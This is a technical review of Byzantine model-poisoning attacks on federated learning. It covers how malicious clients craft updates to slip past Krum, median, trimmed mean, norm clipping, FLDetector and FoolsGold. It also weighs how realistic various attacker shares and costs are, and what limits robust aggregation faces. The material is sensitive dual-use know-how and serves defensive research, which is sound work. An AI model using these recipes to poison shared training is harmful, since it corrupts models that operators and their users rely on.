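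Inner product manipulation, the attack in *Fall of Empires*, is meant to reverse the direction of the server's combined update. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) defines the goal as a negative inner product between the combined update and the honest average. An inner product multiplies two updates entry by entry and adds the results, and a negative value means that they point in broadly opposite directions. If the server uses plain averaging, 10 malicious clients out of 100 must each send more than nine times the honest average, with the sign reversed, to achieve this.

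This assumes that the server accepts such large updates, but a server that uses norm clipping scales them down. The attacker must also know the average of the honest clients' updates, which a few malicious clients can estimate only poorly when client data are non-IID.

### Small shifts within the honest spread

An attacker can also avoid long updates entirely. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, shift every parameter by a small multiple $z$ of its standard deviation across clients. The malicious clients all send

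$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

for parameter $j$, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values. The attacker estimates both from what the malicious clients would have sent if they had trained honestly.

To choose $z$, the attacker works out how far the malicious value can be from the mean and still be the median. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious. The attacker needs two honest clients with more extreme values, because 24 + 2 = 26 is a majority. Baruch and colleagues calculate that (50 − 2) / 50 = 96% of values should lie below the malicious one, which for a normal distribution gives $z = 1.75$. This is somewhat too high, because only 26 clients are honest and on average only about one of them lies beyond 1.75 standard deviations. Using the fraction of honest clients, 24/26, gives a $z$ of about 1.4. In their experiments, they used at most 1.5 to allow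 for errors in the estimates.

The same update can also get past Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours. Honest updates also differ from the mean in every parameter, some above it and some below. With $z = 1$, a malicious update is about as far from each honest update as two honest updates are from each other. The malicious updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero, which gives them the best Krum scores.

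Baruch and colleagues made 20% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10 and had them shift each parameter by one standard deviation ($z = 1$). The model lost 66% of its accuracy under Krum, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. Averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If 24% of clients shift a parameter by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. The robust rules gave the malicious clients more influence than their 20% share.

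The size of a standard deviation also matters. When Baruch and colleagues had every client shift its update by half a standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST but from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. They explain that clients quickly agree on what to change on MNIST, the easier task, which leaves less room for an attacker.

The calculation assumes that the clients' parameters are IID and normally distributed. This is plausible in a data centre that splits one dataset at random, the setting Baruch and colleagues considered. The assumption fails when client data are non-IID. The attacker also needs enough malicious clients in the same round to estimate the spread of the clients' parameters.

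### Optimising against a known rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treat the choice of update as an optimisation problem. Let $w$ be the next global model without the attack and $w'$ the one with it. For each parameter, $s_j$ is +1 if the parameter would have risen without the attack and −1 if it would have fallen. In every round, the attacker looks for the malicious updates that maximise

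$$s^{T}(w - w') = \sum_j s_j\,(w_j - w'_j)$$

The sum is large when the attack pushes many parameters far in the wrong direction. The solution depends on the server's aggregation rule.

Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker sends values just below the lowest honest value if the parameter would have risen without the attack, and just above the highest if it would have fallen. Suppose eight honest clients send 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8, which average 0.45, and two malicious clients send values just below 0.1. The trimmed mean drops the two malicious values, but it also drops the two highest honest values, 0.7 and 0.8, so the remaining values average 0.35. If the honest values were twice as spread out around 0.45, the same attack would lower the result by 0.2 instead of 0.1.

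To attack Krum, one malicious client sends the current global model moved a distance $\lambda$ in the wrong direction for every parameter, and the other malicious clients send nearly identical models. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, Krum compares each model with its 78 nearest neighbours. Nineteen of these come from the other malicious clients, so the malicious model has to be close to only 59 honest ones. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$ and keeps halving it until a simulated Krum selects the malicious model.

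Fang and colleagues tested these attacks with 20 malicious clients out of 100, all taking part in every round. The table gives the error rates of a neural network on MNIST.

| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Attacker knows only its own clients | Attacker knows all clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

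The attack can work without access to the honest clients' updates, especially against Krum. For the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker first trains the malicious clients honestly, uses the results to estimate the range of honest values, and then sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean. The damage was greater on a harder task, classifying images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, where the attacker with partial knowledge raised the error under the trimmed mean from 17% to 69%.

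Fang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker in federated learning rarely has full knowledge. It is less clear how much their attack depends on knowing the aggregation rule. They argue that an operator may publish its rule to gain users' trust, and they found that attacks designed for one rule also worked against others to varying degrees. But *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) found that the attack had no noticeable effect when the attacker did not know the rule.

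### Staying among the honest updates

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore designed two attacks, min-max and min-sum, that work without knowledge of the rule. Both start from the average of the honest updates, $\bar\Delta$, and add a change of size $\gamma$ in a harmful direction $p$, for example directly against the average:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \bar\Delta + \gamma\,p$$

The attacker then searches for the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies a constraint. In min-max, the malicious update's distance from any honest update must not exceed the largest distance between two honest updates:

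$$\max_i \lVert \Delta_{\text{mal}} - \Delta_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$$

In min-sum, the sum of its squared distances from all honest updates must not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update:

$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta_{\text{mal}} - \Delta_i \rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

If four honest clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for a single parameter, the largest distance between two of these values is 0.3. A malicious client can send a value as low as 0.1 and still be within 0.3 of every honest value. A rule that rejected this value would also have to reject the honest client that sent 0.1.

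On CIFAR-10, when the attacker could not see the honest clients' updates, Fang's attack lowered accuracy by 11.8 points and "A Little Is Enough" lowered it by 30.0. The new attacks lowered it by 44.5 points without knowledge of the aggregation rule, and a version designed for the rule lowered it only slightly more, by 45.6 points.

*FedReview* (2024), however, found both min-max and min-sum ineffective in practical federated learning, even when the server had no defence. According to the paper, this is because $\gamma$ is too small for the malicious updates to outweigh the honest ones. If $p$ points directly against the average and 20% of clients are malicious, $\gamma$ has to be more than five times the length of the honest average to reverse the model's direction under plain averaging. The constraints allow this only if the distances between honest updates are large relative to the length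 of their average.

*FedReview* adds that earlier tests mostly used gradients or updates from a few training steps, which are likely to be noisier. This may explain a contrary result in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* by Xie, Fang and Gong (2024). Each client in that paper trained once on about 50 MNIST images, and min-max raised the error under plain averaging from 2.1% to 97.9%, while min-sum raised it only to 2.7%. The attacker in this comparison knew every honest update, which a real attacker would not.

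Researchers still use these attacks to test new defences, for example in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026). Most of these attacks assume that malicious clients exchange information during a round, but *XFED* (2026) presents one in which they do not collude.

### Projected gradient ascent

Pushing against the honest average is an indirect way to raise a model's error, and it may only return the model to an earlier state that still works fairly well. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead look for the direction in which the error rises fastest. The attacker starts from the current global model and runs gradient ascent on honest data from the malicious clients, changing the parameters to raise the error, whereas normal training lowers it. The attacker then adjusts the length of the resulting update so that the server's rule will accept it, a step called projection.

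Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 2, and the loss is half the squared distance from the best value, 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, an honest client's first step moves the parameter to 2.1, while an attacker using gradient ascent moves it to 1.9. The gradient grows as the parameter moves away from 3, so each of the attacker's steps is larger than the last. After ten steps, the attacker's parameter is at about 0.4, a change of about −1.6. If the server clips updates to a length of 0.5, the attacker sends −0.5.

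The attacker needs the current global model, some correctly labelled data and, to choose the right length for the update, the server's aggregation rule. Hijacked phones supply their owners' data, but the current model is harder to get because the server sends it only to the clients it selects. To attack in most rounds, the attacker must control enough phones that the server nearly always selects at least one. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this impractical in large cross-device systems, and in their production tests the attack had little effect against simple norm clipping.

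### Keeping the same direction in every round

The untargeted attacks described so far all calculate a new harmful direction in each round. Xie and colleagues found that, as a result, an attack's later changes partly cancel its earlier ones. Using MNIST and the trimmed mean, they compared the sign of each parameter's malicious change with its sign in the previous round. Cao and Gong's fake-client attack reversed more than 35% of the signs from each round to the next. Fang's attack reversed only about 10% during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error was high. It reversed more than 40% during about the last 1,500 rounds, and the model recovered.

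A change of 0.01 per round adds up to 10 over 1,000 rounds if its direction stays the same. If the direction is random each round, the total is typically about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel out.

The PoisonedFL attack randomly chooses a direction, up or down, for each parameter at the start and keeps it throughout. The attacker doesn't need any data, because moving a model far enough in almost any random direction ruins it. Only the sizes of the changes vary. To set them, the attacker takes the global model's change in the last round and subtracts an estimate of the fake clients' contribution. This gives a rough measure of how large honest changes are for each parameter, and the fake updates copy that pattern. Each fake update's overall length starts at eight times the length of the global model's last change.

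The attacker then checks whether the server is filtering out the updates. If the server were discarding all of them, about half the parameters would still, by chance, have moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. In a model with a million parameters, more than about 501,200 would match that direction by chance less than 1% of the time. If too few match, the attacker makes the updates 30% shorter relative to the model's last change. To do this, the attacker needs only the global models that the server sends out, not the honest updates or the aggregation rule.

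Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones (16.7% of the total), and selected 10% of clients in each round. They tested plain averaging and eight defences. Besides familiar rules, the defences included FLTrust, which compares updates with one that the server computes from its own clean data, and FLAME, which filters and clips updates and adds noise. FLCert trains several models on different groups of clients and takes a majority vote. FLDetector checks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. The table shows error rates with and without the PoisonedFL attack.

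| Defence | MNIST | Purchase | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain averaging) | 2.1% → 90.0% | 8.7% → 99.3% | 34.2% → 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% → 75.3% | 11.1% → 73.6% | 34.8% → 90.0% |
| Median | 4.7% → 86.5% | 16.7% → 70.5% | 34.5% → 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% → 88.7% | 8.4% → 53.9% | 34.7% → 90.0% |
| Norm clipping | 2.3% → 90.3% | 8.3% → 70.7% | 35.0% → 90.0% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% → 88.7% | 21.5% → 67.3% | 34.8% → 88.8% |
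| FLAME | 2.9% → 88.6% | 12.3% → 28.1% | 37.5% → 80.1% |
| FLCert | 3.3% → 88.1% | 18.3% → 43.6% | 37.9% → 90.0% |
| FLDetector | 4.7% → 90.0% | 16.7% → 99.4% | 34.5% → 90.0% |

Random guessing gives an error of 90% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes, and 99% on Purchase, which has 100. The attack also raised the error to between 72% and 90% on Fashion-MNIST and between 75% and 96% on FEMNIST. The seven earlier attacks did better in only two of the 40 combinations of dataset and defence, even though five of them had access to every honest update. One exception was the trimmed mean on Purchase, where Fang's attack raised the error to 70%.

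Norm clipping fails here because it shortens the fake updates without changing their direction. FLDetector fails because the fake updates are consistent from round to round. Xie and colleagues also tried a defence designed for PoisonedFL, which flags clients whose updates keep the same signs. The attacker got past it by reversing about 8% of the signs at random in each round and making those changes tiny. Another defence, which shortened the model's total change over all of training, reduced the error but left it high.

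The attacker's weight still matters, as PoisonedFL did more damage on CIFAR-10 when there were more fake clients. Sixty of them (4.8% of the total) were enough to defeat every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Differences between honest clients' data mattered less than for earlier attacks, which became weaker when the data were close to IID because honest updates were then more alike and left less room for malicious ones. PoisonedFL reduced the model to random guessing at every level of variation tested, since even a small change in each round adds up if its direction never reverses.

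In practice, the attack mainly requires many fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems can keep them out. Against a keyboard app with a billion honest installations, an attacker would need 200 million fake phones to match the main experiments' ratio of one fake client to five honest ones, and 50 million to match the smaller ratio of one to twenty. Against a service with 1,200 members and no identity checks, the same ratios would require only 240 and 60 fake accounts. Xie and colleagues accept that the attack is harder among banks or hospitals, which usually verify one another before training.

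## How many malicious clients take part in training

A malicious client can influence the model only in rounds for which the server selects it. Suppose a share $p$ of all clients is malicious and the server picks $n$ clients at random. Each pick is honest with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all $n$ are honest is $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the round includes at least one malicious client is therefore

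$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This formula is accurate as long as the server picks only a small fraction of the clients.

| Malicious share | Rounds with at least one malicious client (50 selected) | Expected malicious appearances in 500 rounds |
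| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 25 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 250 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 2,500 |
| 20% | over 99.99% | 5,000 |

The effect of a rare appearance depends on the aggregation rule. Under plain averaging, one huge update can overwrite the whole model, so the attacker mainly needs to be selected once. Even if only 0.01% of clients are malicious, the chance of selecting at least one over 500 rounds of 50 clients is about 92%. Under norm clipping with a server learning rate of 1, each malicious client selected in a round can move the model by at most a fiftieth of the maximum update length, $M$. The 2.5 appearances expected at 0.01% then add up to at most 0.05$M$, while the 2,500 expected at 10% could add up to 50$M$.

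Selecting more clients per round does not reduce the attacker's average influence. If the server selects 5,000 clients instead of 50, an attacker who controls 0.01% of clients has at least one in 39% of rounds, but each malicious client has a hundredth of the weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of selected clients with 1% of clients malicious, and the damage hardly changed. The exception was model poisoning under plain averaging, where a single malicious client was enough to stop the model from learning. Larger rounds helped the attacker in that case because they were more likely to include a malicious client.

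Very small rounds create a different risk, because the clients selected may by chance be mostly malicious. The median fails in any round where more than half of them are, or exactly half if the number of clients is even. *FedVal* (2023) uses the binomial distribution to calculate risks of this kind. If 10% of all clients are malicious and the server selects 10 per round, at least half of those selected are malicious in about 0.16% of rounds. The chance of at least one such round in 1,000 is then 80%. With 30 clients per round, it is only about 0.004%. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) considers the extreme case of one client per round, where an aggregation rule has no honest update to compare with a malicious one.

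### The case against shares of 20% to 50%

Earlier studies of untargeted attacks usually simulated 50 to 100 clients, made 20% to 50% of them malicious, and had every client take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that no attacker could control such a large share of clients in a real cross-device system. Controlling a quarter of Gboard's billion installations, for example, would take 250 million phones, and at their estimate of $25 per phone, the hardware alone would cost more than $6 billion.

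They also doubted that anyone with such resources would use them for poisoning. A team that controlled so many phones could steal passwords, fake clicks on advertisements, demand ransoms or change the app's behaviour directly. An insider at the company that makes the app might reach more than 10% of clients, but could probably take over the server as well and so would not need to poison the model through clients.

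"Back to the Drawing Board" proposes limits of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. For Gboard, that still means a million phones for data poisoning and 100,000 for model poisoning. The limits are informed judgements based on surveys and discussions among specialists, including a Google workshop in 2020, and nobody has measured them. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

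The same paper narrows down what the attacker can know and do. An attacker might change data or updates, might or might not see the global model, and might act once or throughout training, which makes eight combinations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two of them realistic:

- The attacker poisons the data once, before training, and never sees the global model.
- The attacker breaks into devices, sees the global model whenever the server selects one of them, and adapts each malicious update to it.

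They reject the other combinations as impossible or pointless. For example, an attacker who can read the model has already broken into the device and would use the stronger method. An attacker who cannot read the model cannot adapt false data to it during training.

### Accuracy under plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these limits with far more clients than earlier studies had used. They split the handwriting of FEMNIST's 3,400 people among 34,000 clients and selected 50 in each of 500 rounds. For CIFAR-10 they selected 25 of 1,000 clients in each of 1,000 rounds, and for Purchase 25 of 5,000 in each of 500 rounds. All three datasets were non-IID. The table gives the model's accuracy under plain averaging.

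| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper by Shejwalkar and colleagues gives two conflicting sets of results for FEMNIST. The table uses those in the introduction, which gives exact accuracies for all three datasets. There, accuracy falls by 2 points under data poisoning and 10 under model poisoning. In the section on plain averaging, it falls from 82.3% by about 5 points under data poisoning and about 2 under model poisoning. No table in the paper lists the underlying values. The discrepancy remains in the version accepted for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

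In the last column, a share of 0.01% is three or four clients out of 34,000, but only half a client out of 5,000 and a tenth of a client out of 1,000. The model-poisoning figures for Purchase and CIFAR-10 therefore cannot correspond to a whole number of malicious clients in the stated populations.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. They consider even a fall of 3 to 7 points on FEMNIST significant for a business, and a loss of 10 points is larger.

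Their measure also favors the defender, because it records the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and 50 clients take part in each round, the first malicious client appears after about 200 rounds on average. Even if that client then ruins the model, the recorded result is still the accuracy reached beforehand. An operator would get that accuracy only by noticing the damage and restoring an earlier copy of the model.

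### Accuracy under norm clipping and other robust rules

The evidence for robust aggregation is much stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack within the proposed limits reduced accuracy by more than about 1 point on any of the three datasets. In most settings, the reduction was still below 1 point when 1% of clients were malicious.

To check whether small effects build up over time, Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran training for 5,000 rounds with model poisoning on 0.1% of clients, ten times their own limit. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm clipping lost less than 5 points.

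Without an attack, clipping matched plain averaging's 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Clipping also needs little computation, because the server only has to measure the length of each update. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs per round for 5,000 clients. The more elaborate rules did not protect better than clipping at high malicious shares. With 10% of clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than clipping on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10.

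### Capping the size of a client's dataset

In the data-poisoning tests above, each malicious client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 false examples. An average honest client had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. To get so many, the attacker pooled the data of all the malicious clients, added random noise to create new examples, and flipped the labels.

A phone could not process that much data in one training round, so Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average honest dataset a realistic maximum. Within that limit, data poisoning did negligible harm under robust rules. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, with at most 1% of clients malicious, it did negligible harm even under plain averaging with false datasets 1,000 times the average size. This result fits the introduction's 2-point loss for FEMNIST better than the 5-point loss, since 20,000 examples is slightly less than 1,000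 times the average.

One recommended defence that adds little overhead is to cap the size of each client's dataset. The server cannot see how many examples a client actually has, so the app on the device would have to enforce the cap. That should work against an attacker who changes only the data. An attacker who controls the app can ignore the cap, so the operator still needs norm clipping against model poisoning.

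Robust rules also work better when honest clients have more data. On FEMNIST, they stopped almost all the damage from both kinds of attack when honest clients averaged 200 examples and 1% of clients were malicious.

### Dishonest customers of honest institutions

In the cross-silo experiment, 50 organisations took part in every round, and each had collected data from many users. Some of these users were attackers, and each gave their organisation false data amounting to 100 times what an average user provided. In one version they were spread evenly across the organisations, and in the other they all belonged to a few. Neither version had a noticeable effect, even under plain averaging. Honest users outweighed the malicious ones within each organisation in the first version, and honest organisations outweighed the corrupted ones in the second.

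This experiment covers a bank with dishonest customers, but not a bank that sends false updates, which Shejwalkar and colleagues considered too unlikely to test. Poisoning a model requires an attacker to stay inside the bank's systems throughout training, whereas a thief can copy its records in a single break-in. A member bank that joined the attack would risk breach of contract, and one that hacked another member would risk prosecution.

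### Attacks that average accuracy can miss

All these tests used untargeted attacks and measured accuracy over all inputs. A model that loses less than 1 point of accuracy may still fail completely on 1% of inputs, and those may be the only ones the attacker cares about. The word-prediction backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only 0.01% of clients, the same share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. The latter acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, although untargeted label flipping has no effect even on a system without defences.

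### Newer estimates and deployed systems

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, agree that most research exaggerates the attacker's power. But they consider it realistic for 1% to 10% of clients to be malicious, which is at least ten times the earlier limits.

They mainly object to studies that place a fixed number of malicious clients in every round. If the server selects 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of having at least four of its clients selected in a round must control 71 clients. They also calculate that an attack lasting five consecutive rounds has a 0.001% chance when the server selects 10% of clients. This second figure is misleading because it is the chance that the server selects one particular client five times in a row. An attacker who controls 10 of the 100 clients has about a 13%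 chance of having at least one selected in each of five consecutive rounds.

Chen and colleagues used 100 clients, plain averaging and six datasets of images, text and tables. They simulated slow devices and lost connections, let malicious clients see only one another's updates, and did not let them scale up their updates as in model replacement. They also averaged the results over the last tenth of training rather than recording only the best round. Under these conditions, the attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset. Several that had looked strong in idealised tests lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's normal accuracy. However, the server selected only 10 clients per round, so each malicious client it selected had about a tenth of the weight, far more than it would have in a large phone system.

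Their survey of nine industrial platforms for federated learning suggests that the defence with the best evidence behind it is not standard. Only IBM's and Alibaba's platforms list robust aggregation rules such as Krum. Seven offer differential privacy, which adds noise to hide any one person's data and normally involves clipping first. If the server does the clipping, those platforms may have some protection against poisoning, though their makers do not advertise it as security.

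Researchers who design attacks have mostly tested high shares of malicious clients. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tests 5% to 20% of 50 clients. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tests 4% to 40%, with at least five fake clients for each malicious one. *XFED* is closer to a real phone system, since the server selects 1% of 10,000 clients per round, but it still tests malicious shares of 1% to 30%. Raj P V and colleagues complain that such inconsistent settings make it hard to tell which results matter in practice.

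### What a client costs

The low limits also depend on the operator keeping fake accounts out. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning.

Mozaffari and colleagues calculated what an attack would cost without such protection, using a network of internet-connected cameras as their example. An attacker can rent hacked devices for $1 each, but only one in a hundred runs the target application and holds real data. A hijacked client with real data therefore costs $100, while any other device can serve as a fake client for $1. To control 10% of the clients in a system with 1,000 honest ones, the attacker has to add about 111 fake clients.

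The table gives the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when 10% of clients were malicious. The two middle columns show mixed attacks, in which an image generator supplies the fake clients with data.

| Rule | 112 fake ($112) | 1 hijacked, 110 fake ($111) | 5 hijacked, 106 fake ($500) | 100 hijacked ($10,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Krum | 1.3 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 49.3 |
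| Norm clipping (limit 0.5) | 26.3 | 29.4 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Median | 27.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

With five real devices and a generator, the attacker did almost as much damage as with 100 real devices, for a twentieth of the price. Real data made the most difference against Multi-Krum, which easily detected fake clients that had none. When the attacker copied the five devices' images to all the fake clients instead of using the generator, the loss under Multi-Krum was only 6.5 points, because the updates were too similar to one another.

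Norm clipping almost eliminated the damage when up to 1% of clients were malicious, but it allowed losses of 26 to 37 points at 10%. Part of the reason is that honest updates become shorter as the model nears its final state, while the attacker can keep sending updates of the maximum length. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the fake clients' updates affected the average more than the honest updates did after about round 1,500.

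A tighter limit reduces the damage but slows learning from honest clients. Without an attack, accuracy was 78.9% with a limit of 0.5 and 83.7% with a limit of 2. With 100 hijacked clients and the looser limit, accuracy fell by 73.7 points, to the level of random guessing.

A hacked camera is more expensive than an account that anyone can open. Neither paper puts a price on an account at an online shop, but if registration is free, the main cost is creating accounts that the shop does not block. At a shop with 10,000 honest users, an attacker would need only about 100 fake accounts to reach a 1% share, and 10 to reach 0.1%. A 1% share of a keyboard app with a billion users would require about 10 million fake phones, each of which would have to pass the operator's checks. Operators do remove fake accounts on a large scale. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a news report that Facebook shut down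 5.4 billion of them in 2019.

In a project with ten hospitals, one malicious member makes up 10% of the clients. To gain that share, an attacker has to corrupt a hospital, break into one, or join under a false identity. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tests the use of false identities by adding fake hospitals to a group of real ones.

One defence, FoolsGold, gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. It worked perfectly while the fake hospitals sent identical updates, even when they made up 60% of the participants. But when the attacker added a little random noise to each fake update, the fake updates resembled one another less than the real ones did, so FoolsGold reduced the weight of the real hospitals instead. Checking each hospital's identity before it joins avoids this problem, because the check does not depend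 on what the updates look like. However, it does not protect against a genuine hospital that trains on inverted labels.

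## Why varied client data makes poisoned updates hard to filter

An operator that cannot check who its clients are has to judge them by their updates. But honest clients with unusual data also send unusual updates, and the operator may have no way to tell those updates from malicious ones.

Suppose ten phones train a keyboard model to suggest the next word after "a glass of". Two of its parameters are the scores for "soda" and "pop". Seven users write "soda", so their phones send the update (1, −1), which raises the first score and lowers the second. The other three phones send (−1, 1). The server receives the same ten updates whether the owners of those three phones are honest people from a region where everyone says "pop" or an attacker controls all three phones and wants the keyboard to suggest that word.

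The median, Krum and a trimmed mean that drops three values at each end all return (1, −1). If the three phones are malicious, this is the correct result, the average of the seven honest updates. If the phones are honest, the correct result is the average of all ten updates, (0.4, −0.4), and the robust rules have left out three of the ten users. Plain averaging returns (0.4, −0.4) in both cases, which gives the attacker 30% of the weight if the phones are malicious. The server receives the same updates in both cases, and the two correct results are 0.85 apart, so any formula based only on the updates will be wrong by at least 0.42 in one of the cases.

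### Robust rules that fail without an attacker

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed that robust aggregation rules can damage a model even when every client is honest. They trained a model on MNIST digits with 20 honest clients, making each digit rarer than the one before. When different clients held different digits (the non-IID version), the model trained with Krum or the median learned only the two or three most common digits.

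An attack called mimic exploits differences between clients' data (non-IID data) by having every malicious client copy the update of one chosen honest client. The server cannot filter out the copies without also filtering out the original. If five phones send "soda" updates and five send "pop" updates, a single malicious phone that copies a "pop" update creates a "pop" majority, so the median falls on the "pop" side in every round.

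The table gives test accuracy in both experiments. In the mimic experiment, all digits were equally common and five of the 25 clients were malicious. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centered clipping starts from an estimate of the average, limits how far each update can be from that estimate, and then averages the updates.

| Rule | No attacker, IID | No attacker, non-IID | Mimic, IID | Mimic, non-IID |
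| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The rules based on finding a typical client did worst because the clients' data varied too much for any client to be typical. Averaging and centered clipping, which keep every client's contribution, lost almost no accuracy.

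Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a remedy called bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, and applies the robust rule to the group averages, which differ less than the individual updates. Averaging in pairs raised the accuracy of models trained with the median on non-IID data from 80.4% to 95.6% without an attacker and from 64.3% to 78.6% under the mimic attack. But one malicious client contaminates its whole group. If 20% of clients are malicious, about 36% of random pairs contain at least one of them.

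### The error that no rule can avoid

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that the ambiguity in the keyboard example limits every training method. They measure how much honest clients differ by the average squared distance between one client's gradient and the average honest gradient, and assume that it never exceeds a limit $\zeta^2$:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{G}} \lVert \nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \le \zeta^2 \quad \text{for all } x$$

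Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of honest clients, $f_j$ is client $j$'s loss, and $f$ is the average honest loss. If all ten phones in the example are honest, and we treat their updates as gradients, the average squared distance is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 3.92 = 1.68. If only the seven "soda" phones are honest, the average is zero.

For any training algorithm, some set of client losses within this limit leads to an expected error of at least

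$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat{x})] - f^* \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta \zeta^2}{\mu}\right)$$

The left side is the gap between the final model's loss and the lowest possible loss. On the right, $\delta$ is the malicious share, $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss functions, and $\Omega$ means "at least a fixed multiple of". Doubling either $\delta$ or $\zeta^2$ doubles this minimum error, and longer training does not reduce it.

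A fixed limit on the differences is often unrealistic, however. Allouah and colleagues give an example with a single parameter $\theta$ and two honest clients, one whose gradient is $\theta$ and one whose gradient is always 0. Their average gradient is $\theta/2$, so the average squared distance from it is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. The paper therefore lets the permitted difference grow with the average gradient:

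$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta) \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta) \rVert^2$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is again the set of honest clients, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}$ is their average loss. $G$ covers differences that remain at the best model, and $B$ covers differences that shrink as the model approaches it. The two-client example satisfies the condition with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

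If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious and $G$ is above zero, an algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon \ge \frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\bigl(n-(2+B^2)f\bigr)}$$

The first condition gives a breakdown point of one half when $B = 0$ and one quarter when $B^2 = 2$. The table shows the minimum error for 100 clients with $G = 1$ and $\mu = 1$.

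| Malicious clients | Minimum error, $B^2 = 0$ | Minimum error, $B^2 = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| 24 | 0.058 | 0.750 |
| 25 | 0.063 | No guarantee possible |

$B$ hardly affects the minimum error with 10 malicious clients, but makes it 13 times as large with 24. Doubling $G$ would quadruple every figure in the table.

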